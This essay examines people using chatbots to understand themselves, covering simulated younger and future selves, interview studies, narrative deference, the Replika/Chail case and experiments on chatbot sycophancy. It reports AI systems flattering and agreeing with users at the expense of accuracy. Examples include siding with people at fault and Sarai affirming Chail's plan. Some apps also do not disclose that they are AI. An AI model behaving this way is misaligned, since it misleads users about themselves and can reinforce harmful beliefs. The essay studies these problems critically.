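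To measure what the diaries contributed, one could ask the model each question many times with Huang's diaries in the prompt, with another girl's, and with none. Blue is a common favourite colour, so the model might guess it without the diaries. If it answered "blue" 14 times out of 20 with Huang's diaries and 13 times without them, the diaries would have contributed almost nothing to the correct answer.

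Salvaggio's other objection is that someone who expects to hear her younger self will hear her in words that GPT-3 might have written for anybody. Huang had hoped that real data from the time would keep her from imagining her younger self from an adult's point of view, but Salvaggio argues that this bias returns when she reads the replies. Huang's own accounts support him. She found the replies eerily close to what she thought she would have said as a child, but she could only judge this from her adult memory. She also noticed that the conversation differed a little from the one she would have expected, and took this as a sign that she had reached a "more authentic" version of the girl. If matches and mismatches both count in the simulation's favor, no reply could show that it is wrong.

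Her selection of entries had a similar effect. She valued her younger self's optimism, but she had left out most of what she wrote after she became jaded. Salvaggio adds that ten years of diaries don't contain a single "younger self", since a person's vocabulary, interests and self-awareness change between 13 and 23. Huang reduced this problem by focusing on a few years, although children also change a lot between 10 and 14.

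### Three things Huang might have gained

The philosopher Marya Schechtman discusses Huang's experiment in a 2026 paper. The paper considers what kind of self-knowledge might emerge from such a conversation, according to *Talking to Myself With AI*, a lecture at the University of Hamburg (Osler, 2026). In *Personal identity and mental time travel*, Schechtman (2024) asks what people mean when they say that memories make us who we are. They might mean that the memories themselves do this, or that past experiences do it and memories only give us knowledge of those experiences. GPT-3 had no childhood to remember, so at best it could give Huang knowledge of hers, and whether it did depends on what she is supposed to have learned.

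A claim that Huang already cared about mental health at twelve would need evidence from her diaries or from people who knew her. If a reply leads her to a particular entry, she can read it, and the model has served as an index. Every's *Can GPT-3 Explain My Past and Tell Me My Future* describes a writer using GPT-3 this way. He asked when he had been happiest, and it found and summarised the relevant journal entries. But the reply Huang got about mental health didn't point to an entry, and the model might have named the topic without her diaries, since many people online write about it. The simulations in Park's study could be scored because the real participants answered the same questions. Huang's simulation can't be scored this way because nobody can question her twelve-year-old self.

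Huang wondered whether such a tool could have told her at 15 what she would want to do. Harrelson argues in *Narrative Identity and Diachronic Self-Knowledge* that some descriptions of an event can be asserted only in retrospect, which helps explain why the reply impressed her. "That was the day I met my husband" may be true of a day when nobody could have said it. In the same way, Huang may be right to say now that her worries about her friends were the start of her interest in mental health. It doesn't follow that as a girl she had a cause and would have named it. The simulation blurs this difference by giving the adult's description in the child's voice. Harrelson also argues that people's stories about themselves are biased by their existing self-image, and that they have no privileged knowledge of their own past. On that view, Huang's feeling that a reply was right is weak evidence that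 it was. Her elementary school friends, who tell her that she is still the same person, have some independent evidence because they knew her as a child.

Huang seems to have most valued gaining a kinder attitude to herself. An attitude doesn't have to be accurate in the way a memory does, and Marginal Revolution comments on her story that "Placebos work too!" To test whether the conversation helped, researchers could assign some people to talk to a simulated younger self and others to reread their diaries, then compare them some weeks later. Salvaggio complained that the press had covered the method without mentioning that nobody had tested it, and he considers the method bad advice for people who are depressed.

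However, a new attitude can come with a factual belief. "My younger self would be proud of me" is a claim about what a real child would have thought, and a reply that GPT-3 might have given to anyone is hardly evidence for it. "I've been too hard on myself" is a safer conclusion, because Huang can support it with what she has done.

A reply can also be useful because it makes someone think, even if it is inaccurate. The answer about love and freedom could be wrong about the girl Huang was and still lead her to ask which matters more to her now. If she then decides between them, agentialists would say the decision is how she learns what she values. A line in a novel might have had the same effect. To show that these conversations help in this way, studies would need to find that people reflect more, or better, after them than they otherwise would. Salvaggio expects the opposite. People who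 reread an old notebook have to work out for themselves which parts they still accept and which they want to let go of, and he thinks they are tempted to skip that work when a model answers from the notebook for them.

### Keeping oneself company

In her Hamburg lecture, Osler starts from Schechtman's paper but focuses more on what it is like to talk to oneself through a chatbot, including in more ordinary ways than Huang's. She draws on the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, who described solitude as being with oneself as a "two-in-one". Arendt thought that critical thinking depends on this inner dialogue, and Osler asks whether talking to an AI system could support it.

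Osler notes elsewhere that people who keep diaries often work out what they feel as they write, and that a chatbot differs from a diary because it responds. A response might keep someone thinking when she would otherwise have stopped. But in Arendt's dialogue the same person speaks on both sides, so she raises objections knowing everything she has done. Younger Michelle had only a few thousand words to draw on, all picked by Huang, so it could not catch her out.

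The experience was ambiguous in the way that interests Osler. Huang compared it to typing to friends on an instant messenger as a teenager, as if the girl were sitting at another computer. When she asked the girl how she was feeling and the girl replied "overwhelmed", Huang wrote back the things she had always wanted to hear at eight. That message was entirely her own. She remembered wanting to hear those words, and they would mean as much even if the simulation were inaccurate. Her message seems closer to Arendt's two-in-one than any of GPT-3's replies.

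### A self at sixty

*Future You* (Pataranutaporn, Winson and colleagues, 2024) describes a chatbot that plays its user at age 60. The researchers wanted to strengthen *future self-continuity*, how connected people feel to the person they will become. Researchers measure it by asking people how similar they feel to their future self, how vividly they can imagine that self and how much they like it. There is some evidence that helping people picture their future selves affects what they do. In an earlier study, bank customers who saw images of their future selves were 16 percent more likely to pay into a retirement account.

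A user first answers questions about her life, including its low points and turning points, and about the career, family and finances she hopes to have at 60. She uploads a photograph, which the software ages. GPT-3.5 then turns her answers into "future memories". For example, someone who hopes to teach biology in Boston gets a retired teacher's memory of helping a struggling student pass the course. The instructions to the model describe the user at 60 as "successful" in the chosen career and able to give "definitive advice", though the chatbot tells her at the start that her future might turn out differently.

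The trial included 344 people aged 18 to 30. Some talked to a simulation of their future self for 10 to 30 minutes. Others talked to a generic chatbot, answered the life questions without a conversation, or only completed the surveys that everyone took before and after. The table shows the average changes on seven-point scales.

| Measure | Future self (73 people) | Generic chatbot (103) | Life questions only (76) | Surveys only (92) |
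|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | −0.68 | −0.12 | −0.04 | +0.21 |
| Feeling unmotivated | −0.77 | −0.58 | −0.14 | +0.15 |
| Future self-continuity | +0.42 | +0.06 | +0.22 | 0.00 |
| Self-reflection | −0.04 | +0.02 | +0.08 | −0.03 |
| Insight | +0.03 | +0.04 | −0.07 | −0.07 |

The clearest result was that future self-continuity rose more in the future-self group than in any other. Anxiety also fell more in this group than in the two groups that had no conversation, but the difference from the generic chatbot group was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059). The generic chatbot also made people feel less unmotivated, so some of the benefit may come from having any conversation at all. Self-reflection and insight didn't change, which counts against the idea that these conversations prompt people to reflect, although a questionnaire about general habits might not detect the effect of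 a single half-hour conversation.

Participants took the second survey straight after the conversation, so the trial can't show whether the effects lasted. The groups also ended up uneven. If more people failed the attention checks or had technical trouble in the longer conditions, those who remained may have been unusually patient or keen.

A later version of the system used Claude 4 and let people talk to their future selves by text, through a clone of their own voice or through an animated face. *Future You* (Albrecht, Yin et al., 2025) compared these three versions with a neutral-voice chatbot in a study of 92 people, with 23 in each group. All three increased future self-continuity by 0.60 to 0.76 points more than the neutral chatbot, and none was reliably better than the others. This time, anxiety and other emotions did not differ significantly after correction for testing many outcomes,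 but with such small groups the study could easily have missed an effect as large as the one in 2024. People who found the conversation more persuasive tended to feel more connected to their future selves afterwards.

People can feel connected to a future self without knowing what that self will be like. Participants in the 2024 trial noticed that their simulated future selves led different lives but seemed to share their values. Pataranutaporn and colleagues suggest that this could help correct the "end-of-history illusion", people's tendency to underestimate how much they will change. It might just as well strengthen the illusion, because the simulated self shared the user's values as a result of how the system made it. The system built it from her present answers and designed it to stress what the two had in common. A user who comes away feeling more similar to herself at 60 may have become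 less accurate about how much she will change.

### Learning from a future that hasn't happened

Huang could have found out if her simulation had invented a childhood friend, but a simulated future self's memories can't be checked this way. In Popular Science's *I spoke to a 60-year-old AI version of myself*, a reporter's older self recalls that someone "passed away unexpectedly before my book was even published". The system made this up, but there are no facts yet to check it against.

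Researchers could test a system's forecasts by giving it the answers that people now aged 55 gave to similar questionnaires at 25, then comparing its predictions with their lives since. Future You retells the user's hopes as memories instead of forecasting, so the woman who wants to teach in Boston can't learn from it whether she would get a job there or enjoy it.

A user may learn something about what she wants now by talking to a simulated future self. Lawlor's Katherine worked out that she wanted another child from how happy she felt when she imagined one. A user who listens to herself at 60 describing 30 years in a classroom might notice that she is bored, or envious. Her reaction is real even though the story is fiction. But it is weak evidence of how she would feel living that life, because people are poor at predicting their feelings. They tend to overestimate how long an achievement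 will make them happy and how long a setback will hurt. A well-told story can also make an unattractive life appealing.

In *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested how such stories affect real decisions. They asked 192 people aged 18 to 28 to name a choice they were unsure about, such as whether to become a doctor or an engineer. Some then spent at least seven minutes talking to animated versions of themselves, 30 years older, who had taken one path or the other. A control group thought the decision over as they usually would.

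Among people who met both future selves, 34 percent changed their preference, compared with 11 percent of the control group. People who met only one were somewhat more likely to move towards that option, but these differences did not reach the usual threshold for significance, although the paper's abstract calls them significant. Thinking alone made the control group feel closer to their future selves, by as much as the others did. The study ended the same day, so it can't show whether anyone chose better. Those who changed their minds tended to report weaker intentions to follow through.

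A third group also met a future self who had taken a path that the system suggested based on their goals. Someone torn between medicine and engineering who liked teaching might meet a professor of bioengineering. One in five people in this group came to prefer the new option, compared with one in 37 in the control group. Poonsiriwong and colleagues call their avatars "simulations, not prophecies", and a suggested path can be worth considering even if the avatar doesn't predict the future. The person can then talk to a real professor of bioengineering, who can also describe difficulties such as periods without grant funding. The avatars would be unlikely to mention such difficulties, because the researchers designed them to show how each choice could turn out well.

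## Asking a chatbot to explain one's own life

People also ask ordinary chatbots to interpret their experiences, without having the chatbot play their older or younger self. Kvietkute and Ness (2025), in *Encountering Generative AI*, interviewed 16 young adults in Norway who use ChatGPT this way. One had pasted in a 5,000-word autobiography and asked whether its patterns made sense. Other questions included "Why do I always fall for unavailable partners?" and whether a childhood experience could explain a present reaction.

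These people already knew whom they had fallen for and what had happened to them as children. They wanted to understand themselves, but they often built part of an interpretation into their questions. A woman who asks why she always falls for unavailable people may have no pattern to explain if only two of her five partners were unavailable. A chatbot that goes straight to possible causes doesn't check whether "always" is accurate.

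Asking a chatbot why you did something is also a problem. Nisbett and Wilson found that people often explain their behaviour by citing whatever would plausibly cause it. A language model has learned from a vast amount of writing which causes people usually cite, so it can produce a plausible explanation for almost anything. That makes it a good source of the outsider's guess, which a real insight has to beat. One of the Norwegian participants noticed the problem: "It always tries to find links, even when they might not be there."

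### Four tensions

Kvietkute and Ness draw on the philosophers Paul Ricœur and Michel Foucault. Ricœur held that people form a self by arranging events into a story. Foucault wrote about "technologies of the self", the practices by which people work on themselves to become happier, wiser or better. Kvietkute and Ness treat ChatGPT as involved in both activities, and describe four tensions in how participants felt about it.

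One tension is between efficiency and meaning. Participants liked finishing in minutes what used to take hours, but one found it "a bit sad" to need AI in order to be creative. Another is between supporting relationships and replacing them. One participant who had heard that they could sound too strict used ChatGPT to phrase messages more kindly. Others consulted it because that was easier than bothering a friend, though they found some of its social advice generic.

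The tension between depth and superficiality bears most directly on self-knowledge. One participant said that ChatGPT had revealed patterns they hadn't noticed, although some of the links were a stretch. Another said that it offered nothing truly new but prompted them to see things differently. Kvietkute and Ness conclude that participants valued the interpretations less for their truth than for making them think. Using a guess this way is sensible if the person also does some checking. Otherwise, she may come to believe she has learned something about herself when she has only considered an interesting idea.

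The last tension is over whether the user or the chatbot decides. Participants consulted the same chatbot about holidays, degrees, political parties and whether certain sexual practices were normal. Many asked for arguments or information and then decided for themselves. Others came closer to letting the chatbot decide, and one admitted, "Sometimes I just do what it says".

### What sixteen interviews can show

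The researchers recruited the 11 women and five men, aged 20 to 25, with posters on a large university campus. Participants had to use ChatGPT regularly for reflective or emotionally meaningful purposes. The study therefore gives a detailed account of why some young Norwegians use chatbots to understand themselves, and of their doubts about it, but can't show how many do so.

It may also have missed some uses. Kvietkute and Ness report that no substantially new themes emerged after about nine interviews, which suggests that they had covered the common ones. But if one reflective user in twenty asks ChatGPT to judge arguments with a partner, even a random sample of 16 reflective users would include nobody who does so 44 percent of the time (0.95^16).

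The researchers didn't try to establish whether ChatGPT's interpretations were correct, and they relied on participants' descriptions of their own use, which can be far off. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions* (2026) cites a study in which 92.9 percent of users behaved in their chat logs as if they were seeking companionship, but only 11.8 percent explicitly acknowledged using AI for it. A broad definition of companionship may explain some of that gap, but the gap is still a reason for caution about the Norwegian finding that few participants used ChatGPT for sustained emotional support. Several participants considered AI friendship sad or inferior, so they had a motive not to see their own use that way.

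### A summary nobody asked for

A chatbot can also offer an account of someone's life without being asked. Grant Blashki, a doctor and associate professor at the University of Melbourne, describes one in *When AI seems to know you better than you know yourself* (2026). At the end of 2025, ChatGPT presented him with a summary of his year, based on 909 conversations. It named three themes: his work on AI tools for family doctors, his teaching and writing on planetary health, and the creative things he does with his family. It also produced a pixel-art picture of his belongings, including a stethoscope, a laptop and a mug of peppermint tea.

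Blashki found the portrait uncomfortably accurate. He was bothered that he had accepted it "without question", as though it were a considered verdict, when he had done none of the work that self-knowledge usually takes. He argues that people form their identities by working out what their experiences mean, and that those who leave this to a machine become easier to steer.

He may have accepted the summary less carelessly than he suggests. He knew how he had spent the year, and he would presumably have objected if it had named an unrelated theme, such as competitive sailing. If so, his memory supported the three themes even though he didn't stop to consult it, but he also learned little from the summary.

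The summary is a weaker guide to which parts of his life matter most. The 909 conversations cover only what he discussed with ChatGPT, and someone who builds AI tools has an obvious reason to discuss them with an AI. He might never mention a friendship or a bereavement. The Christmas photographs had a similar problem because they over-represented the happy hours. A longer record doesn't solve this. Blashki notes that some current systems can process one or two million tokens (words or parts of words) at once, far more than Michelle Huang could give GPT-3, but they can still use only what they receive.

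Blashki also imagines an AI system noticing that someone's questions have shifted towards stress, sleep and coping, and asking whether they are all right. As a doctor, he is excited by the possibility of catching burnout early, but he stresses that such inferences are interpretations. They could be wrong because the system may not know whom a question is about. When he asked an AI assistant about a child's rash, it asked whether the child was a patient or one of his grandchildren. A run of questions about insomnia might likewise mean that he was sleeping badly, or that several of his patients were.

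### Stories that take shape in conversation

People seldom work out their stories entirely alone. In *Narrative gaslighting*, Fabry (2025) points out that people often tell stories about themselves in everyday conversation and make sense of events with others. Osler explains that a friend's questions draw attention to some parts of an experience and away from others, her reactions affect how the speaker judges her own actions, and she may suggest her own interpretation. For example, Osler's sister would agree that Osler is a bossy older sister, but would raise an eyebrow if Osler called herself a quiet one.

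Other people can also do damage. A family may keep bringing up someone's childhood mistakes until she finds it hard to see herself as an adult, and a malicious partner may discourage any story in which she is capable. Fabry describes a form of narrative gaslighting called "conceptual interference", which means repeatedly undermining someone's competence to apply a concept such as sexual harassment to events. The label matters because it changes what a woman concludes from her experience. She may have blamed herself for a series of awkward evenings until she saw them as harassment by her manager.

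A chatbot can do some of what a listener does. In Osler's example, she tells Claude about an uncomfortable conversation at work, and it replies that she was brave to have it. She might not have thought of herself as brave otherwise. A paper diary couldn't have suggested that interpretation or asked what happened next.

Osler's sister can question Osler's account of the conversation at work because she has watched Osler for decades and has evidence that Osler didn't give her. A chatbot usually has only the user's account. It can detect contradictions in that account, but it can't tell if Osler shouted at her colleague and left this out. If it calls her brave, she has no reason to treat that as a second opinion from someone who was there.

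A therapist also depends largely on what a client says. But she can hear a tremor in his voice, notice that he always changes the subject when his father comes up, and return to that subject the next week even if he would rather not. Her training and professional duties give him some reason to trust her interpretations besides their sounding right. One Norwegian participant called ChatGPT a mix of diary and therapist. This fits how the conversation felt, but ChatGPT cannot observe the user as a therapist can, and the conversation, unlike a diary, includes words the user didn't write.

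### When the other account takes over

*Narrative deference*, by the philosopher Eleanor Byrne (2024), describes a stronger kind of dependence on other people. Narrative deference means letting another party's account of one's experience take authority over one's own. Byrne's definition, which Osler quotes, also requires the experience to be central to the person's story about herself, so accepting a friend's word about which restaurant they went to last month wouldn't normally count.

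Byrne is mainly interested in illness. An ill woman might defer to her parents to keep a coherent or attractive story about her life, to her doctor to make sense of an overwhelming situation, or to her partner to avoid a quarrel. Byrne accepts that deference can bring benefits, but warns that it leaves a person's most basic sense of self vulnerable. Some of these reasons for deferring also have more to do with truth than others. A doctor may know what happened while a patient was delirious, whereas avoiding a quarrel gives her a reason to go along with her partner's version but no evidence that it is true.

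Osler grants that a chatbot isn't in a position to narrate events that its user has forgotten, since it wasn't there. She thinks that people may still defer to its interpretations because it seems both impartial and personal. A friend who knows the user well may be biased in their favor, while a psychology textbook is impartial but contains nothing specific to them. A chatbot converses like a person and remembers what the user has told it, and it also seems to be an objective technology that draws on more information than any friend could have.

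Companies design a chatbot's personality, and it tends to agree with its users, so it isn't neutral. Its training data may include a good deal about people in general, but its information about a particular user comes mostly from her. If she defers to its account of her life, she may be giving special authority to a combination of her own words and a generalisation.

How she responds when the two accounts conflict helps distinguish deference from ordinary persuasion. Suppose she believes she left a job because it bored her, and a chatbot suggests that she was afraid of failing. If she rereads her messages from that month, finds them full of worry about an appraisal and changes her mind, evidence has persuaded her. If she gives up her own explanation only because the chatbot offered another, she has deferred. She may still be right, but only by luck, as Kate would have been about her mother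 if her therapist's guess had been correct.

Osler's argument is philosophical, and the Norwegian interviews support it only in part. Some participants saw ChatGPT as a mentor and valued its apparent neutrality, as she would expect. But they also questioned how much it could know about them, and they deferred to it most clearly on what to do rather than on what their lives meant. They were unusually reflective users, though, and people who often question ChatGPT may have been more likely to answer a poster about it.

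### Whose lives the model learned from

Deferring to a chatbot is riskier if its interpretations are biased. Osler argues that models absorb prejudices from their training data, and that people are more likely to trust the results when they seem to come from impartial analysis. She worries that this may nudge people from marginalised groups towards stories that fit what the dominant culture expects of them.

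Her evidence concerns related problems. In 2018, Safiya Noble showed that search engines reproduced and amplified prejudices about race and gender. In 2024, Leidinger and Rogers examined stereotypes in language models and found that the most toxic ones were about peoples and ethnicities, followed by nationalities, gender and sexual orientation. Newer models have since replaced the ones they studied. A model may also avoid insulting a group and still interpret its members' lives differently from other people's, so a test for insults can't show whether it does this.

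Researchers could test for the second by submitting the same account of a quarrel at work hundreds of times, changing only the writer's name or nationality, and counting how often the reply suggests that the writer overreacted. Suppose a chatbot suggested overreaction to 30 percent of women and 20 percent of men who told the same story. Roughly a third of the women who received the suggestion would have received it because of their sex, but none of them could tell from her own reply whether she was among them.

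Kvietkute and Ness argue that ChatGPT's training data often encode a less obvious bias, a picture of the self as an individual project to be optimised. A nurse who asks why she is always exhausted may then get suggestions about boundaries and morning routines, when the main cause is that her ward is short-staffed. Even if nothing in the reply is insulting or false, it would encourage her to see the exhaustion as her own failing, much as a sleep score can make a bad night seem like the sleeper's fault.

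### What people gain from talking to a machine

A friend may know someone far better than a chatbot does, but cannot help interpret an experience that person has kept private. Osler cites evidence that some people would rather tell a chatbot than a person about embarrassing or highly personal matters, and a Norwegian participant valued getting an answer "without feeling embarrassed". In Science Norway's *Young people prefer AI when they have questions about mental health*, Marita Skjuve, a researcher at SINTEF Digital, similarly explains that adolescents need someone to talk to but may find it hard to approach even people they trust.

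Aditya Kumar Purohit and Hendrik Heuer (2026) found that mental health patients liked the lack of judgment when talking to language models, and being able to control the pace of the conversation. The models also helped them organise their thoughts and see them in a different light. But the patients set clear limits on what the models were for, based on their experience of therapy. People who have never had therapy may find those limits harder to set.

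Osler also suggests that a chatbot might help lonely people. Sarah Drews Lucas, drawing on Hannah Arendt, argues that lonely people can feel that they don't appear to others as unique, and so lose their sense of who they are. A chatbot that responds to the details of their day might restore some of that sense. The effect may not last, since many users know that nobody is recognising them. Some Norwegian participants dismissed ChatGPT's empathy as fake, while others found it comforting anyway.

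In *AI Companions for Philosophical Health* (2025), the philosophical practitioner Luis de Miranda makes a more ambitious proposal, that chatbots could help people bring their thoughts, values and actions into line. If someone said that her purpose in life had little effect on her days, his chatbot would ask what makes the purpose feel disconnected from her daily choices, and perhaps introduce a philosopher's account of what it is to care deeply about something. She would decide which questions and concepts fit. An ordinary chatbot might instead offer tips on setting goals. In Uppsala University's *Philosophical health for the masses* (2025), de Miranda says that chatbots can't nurture philosophical health without proper guidance.

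The paper includes a survey that asked 288 people which statements about body, self, belonging, possibility, purpose and worldview they agreed with. Among the respondents, 47.6 percent reported a strong sense of purpose and 38.9 percent said that their life's mission shaped their existence. De Miranda treats the difference as a gap between recognising a purpose and living by it. The percentages alone don't show how many people had such a gap, because that depends on how far the two groups overlapped. The survey didn't test whether talking to an AI system helped any of the respondents. De Miranda's organisation has offered a free chatbot called Philai since June 2025, but the paper describes it without evaluating its effects.

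There is little controlled evidence that such conversations produce insight. In the *Future You* trial, scores for self-reflection and insight barely changed. Other studies have measured how people feel, with mixed results. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025) found that following the advice did not improve people's well-being, but *Reflective Agency* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Zulfikar and colleagues in which AI-generated suggestions based on people's memories improved their mental health. Neither result settles whether people came to understand themselves better, because someone can feel better after believing a flattering falsehood or feel miserable for a while after learning something true.

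### Journaling apps that leave the interpreting to the writer

Kim and colleagues propose a way to get help from AI while protecting "reflective agency", a person's capacity to interpret her own experiences. They take from Aristotle the idea that a voluntary action originates in the person who acts, and from Martin Heidegger and Don Ihde the idea that technology influences how people experience things. They turn these ideas into five principles for designing AI journaling tools and use the principles to review six apps.

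| Principle | What the app should do | What the review found |
|---|---|---|
| Internal origination | Let the user start the reflection and find the meaning | Day One mainly offers templates, while Mindsera automatically generates summaries with figures such as "25% stress and 75% frustration" |
| Calibrated responsiveness | Help more or less depending on the user's state | Replika adapts to the user's mood, while Wysa follows a more fixed structure |
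| Reflective ambiguity | Leave room for several interpretations | Rosebud and Mindsera show an overview straight after an entry, and Youper turns feelings into metrics |
| Transparency of mediation | Show how the app reached its output | No app explained its inferences or volunteered during a conversation that it was AI |
| Self-continuity and ethical flourishing | Connect present and past, and encourage users to examine their values | Mindsera tracks recurring topics, while Wysa keeps sessions separate and answered ongoing stress with a gratitude list |

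The researchers also surveyed 20 people who had used at least one of the apps. Sixteen wanted to start the reflection themselves always or most of the time. Thirteen disagreed that an entry rephrased by AI would still reflect their own thoughts. Yet 18 were willing to consider or reflect on an AI system's interpretations, and only one wanted to interpret everything alone. When discussing difficulties in their lives, more wanted objective advice (11) or insightful questions (10) than soothing words (5).

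Fifteen respondents found it very helpful when AI expanded their entries, compared with ten when it condensed them into summaries or tags. Kim and colleagues take this as support for leaving the meaning of entries open. But the survey's examples of expansion included interpretations as well as prompts, and an interpretation can fix an entry's meaning as firmly as a summary can. The researchers also acknowledge that what users prefer may differ from what is good for them in the long run.

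The principles can conflict. To adjust its help to a user's emotional state, an app first has to judge that state, which is one of the things she was supposed to interpret for herself. Doing this well may also require collecting a lot of personal data. And an app that never settles on an interpretation may be little use to someone who turned to it because she couldn't make sense of her week.

Kim and colleagues write that insights must arise from within, which is too strict as a condition of self-knowledge. People often learn about themselves from someone else's remark. Schwitzgebel's wife, for example, was the one who noticed that he was angry about the dishes. Where an idea came from matters less than whether the person had good grounds for accepting it. The principle makes more sense as a precaution, because a ready-made interpretation may stop someone from looking for those grounds.

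Timing can provide some of that protection. Kim and colleagues cite research in which suggestions made after people had finished writing preserved their sense of authorship better than suggestions made while they wrote. Similarly, someone who wants to ask an ordinary chatbot why she keeps falling out with her brother could first write down her own explanation and the last few quarrels she remembers. She could then see where the chatbot's answer differs from hers and check it against the quarrels.

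## A chatbot that confirms what its user already believes

Comparing a chatbot's explanation with one's own helps only if the chatbot might disagree. On 2 December 2021, 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail joined Replika, an app for creating artificial companions, and made one called Sarai. Three days later he told Sarai he was an assassin. On Christmas Day, a police officer found him in the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, and Chail said he was there to kill the Queen.

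Osler uses the case to show how chatbots can help people build stories about themselves that lose touch with reality. In her account, Chail believed he was a highly trained assassin, and Sarai confirmed this and reassured him of his abilities. The court's findings in *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023) are more complicated.

### What Chail asked and how Sarai replied

Some of Sarai's replies encouraged him. On 13 December, Chail asked if he was mad, delusional, insecure or all three, and Sarai replied that it did not think so. On 22 December, he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and it told him that would be all right. But when he wrote that he would probably die, Sarai answered that his purpose was to live. On Christmas Eve, it told him that it would never let him die, but agreed that they would be united in death.

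Chail sometimes tested what he was talking to. On 18 December he suggested to Sarai that it loved him only because of its programming, and it answered, "I'm a robot through and through." The next day it told him that their love was real. Hilliard thought Chail did not accept the results of these tests.

Chail's journal doesn't fit the idea that he simply believed he was highly trained, because in it he described himself as having "no combat experience, average fitness" and a crossbow bought online. Hilliard found that by Christmas Chail held other delusions. He thought his life's purpose was to avenge injustices such as the 1919 Amritsar massacre, in which British troops fired on a crowd of Indians. He identified as "Darth Chailus", a Star Wars-style villain. He also believed the app put him in touch with a being he would join after death.

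The dates limit what the app can have caused. Chail told a psychiatrist that he came up with the plan in early 2021. In September he searched for the royal family's Christmas arrangements, and he bought the crossbow on 9 November, more than three weeks before he joined Replika. Hilliard concluded that the idea of killing the Queen came before Chail's psychosis, which began in September at the earliest.

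Replika therefore didn't give Chail his plan, but it may have strengthened it. Two of the three psychiatrists in the case thought so, although they disagreed about whether he was psychotic. Chail also said joining Sarai in the afterlife was quite a big motive. But he told police he gave himself up because he remembered Sarai's message that his purpose was to live, and Hilliard accepted this. Hilliard sentenced him to nine years in custody, beginning in a secure hospital.

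### How training for approval produces agreement

*Sycophancy* is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. It comes partly from a common training method. Developers show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They use thousands of these choices to build a scoring program that predicts which answers people will prefer, then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

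Suppose two answers are equally accurate, but one flatters the person asking, and raters choose it 55 percent of the time. The scoring program will then give flattering answers slightly higher scores. A model trained only to get the highest score would flatter every time, even though raters preferred flattery only slightly. Developers limit this effect in practice, but collecting more ratings from people with the same preference won't remove it.

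Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic researchers found in 2024 that human preference judgments partly drive sycophancy. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that made ChatGPT too flattering.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this habit most thoroughly in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They tested 11 models on requests for advice, quarrels and descriptions of harmful acts, and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. One set of 2,000 cases came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51 percent of the time. In one case, someone had left rubbish hanging on a branch in a park that had no bins. ChatGPT blamed the park and, according to Fortune, called the litterer "commendable"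 for looking for a bin.

### Steering a chatbot towards a preferred story

Besides sycophancy and narrative deference, which gives the chatbot too much authority over a person's story, Osler worries that users may have too much control over the chatbot. They can get it to endorse the story they prefer through what they disclose, how they phrase it and how long they continue. The chatbot's endorsement then feels like agreement from someone else, although users are largely agreeing with themselves.

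The simplest way to get a chatbot to confirm a belief is to leave out relevant facts. A woman tells a chatbot that her brother shouted at her and leaves out that she had been reading his messages. The chatbot replies that his anger was out of proportion, which is a fair judgment of what she described. She may not be lying, since people who are upset often forget what they did first.

A user who keeps asking can get the answer she wants even from a chatbot that often disagrees with her. If each attempt has a 30 percent chance of producing that answer, five attempts give her an 83 percent chance of getting it at least once (1 − 0.7⁵). If she stops when she gets it and remembers only the last reply, she'll think the chatbot agrees with her. Chail's questions about whether Sarai's love was real followed this pattern, whatever he intended.

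In a long conversation, each of the chatbot's replies also depends on everything already said. Once the chatbot has accepted that the brother is "controlling", it and the user may both keep using the word without questioning it, and later questions will be about how to deal with a controlling brother.

Offering people a less agreeable chatbot may not help. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people tried sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots without labels. Almost 55 percent most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it had understood them best, but were no more likely than the other participants to say its advice was the most useful.

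### What agreement does to people's view of themselves

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments on whether flattery changes how people judge their own conduct. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Everyone then rated, on seven-point scales, how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologise or repair the relationship in other ways. The table shows the average difference between those who received agreement and those who received criticism.

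| Experiment | Participants | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the reply's tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real dispute, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller for real disputes, perhaps because people already had firm views about them, but a full point on a seven-point scale is still a large change after one conversation. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute, and 75 percent of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received agreement.

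These experiments compare agreement with criticism, so they can't show how much of the difference came from agreement making people surer of themselves and how much from criticism making them less sure. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral reply because people often took neutral replies as agreement.

When Ibrahim and colleagues included a neutral chatbot for comparison, the effect on people's judgments of themselves largely disappeared. In an experiment with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. In a longer trial, 1,364 people talked to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot 12 times over three weeks, or had no chatbot. When people compared themselves with the average person, the sycophantic group's self-ratings were only 0.06 standard deviations more favourable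 than the neutral group's, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The two groups did not differ in intellectual humility either.

Steve Rathje and colleagues found a clearer effect on self-image in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, which reports three experiments with 3,285 people in total. According to *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026), participants in the first experiment discussed gun control with a chatbot that validated their views, one that questioned them, or one with no special instructions, while a control group talked to a chatbot about cats and dogs. The second covered abortion, immigration and healthcare. After short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot, people held more extreme opinions, felt more certain of them, and were more inclined to rate themselves above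 average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

The two teams may have reached different results because Rathje's participants discussed politics and rated themselves soon afterwards, while Ibrahim's discussed personal problems and rated themselves after three weeks. A brief lift in self-esteem could fade between conversations. It is too early to conclude that chatbots give people lastingly inflated views of themselves. There is better evidence that agreeable chatbots make people more certain about the topic they discuss, at least compared with chatbots that argue back.

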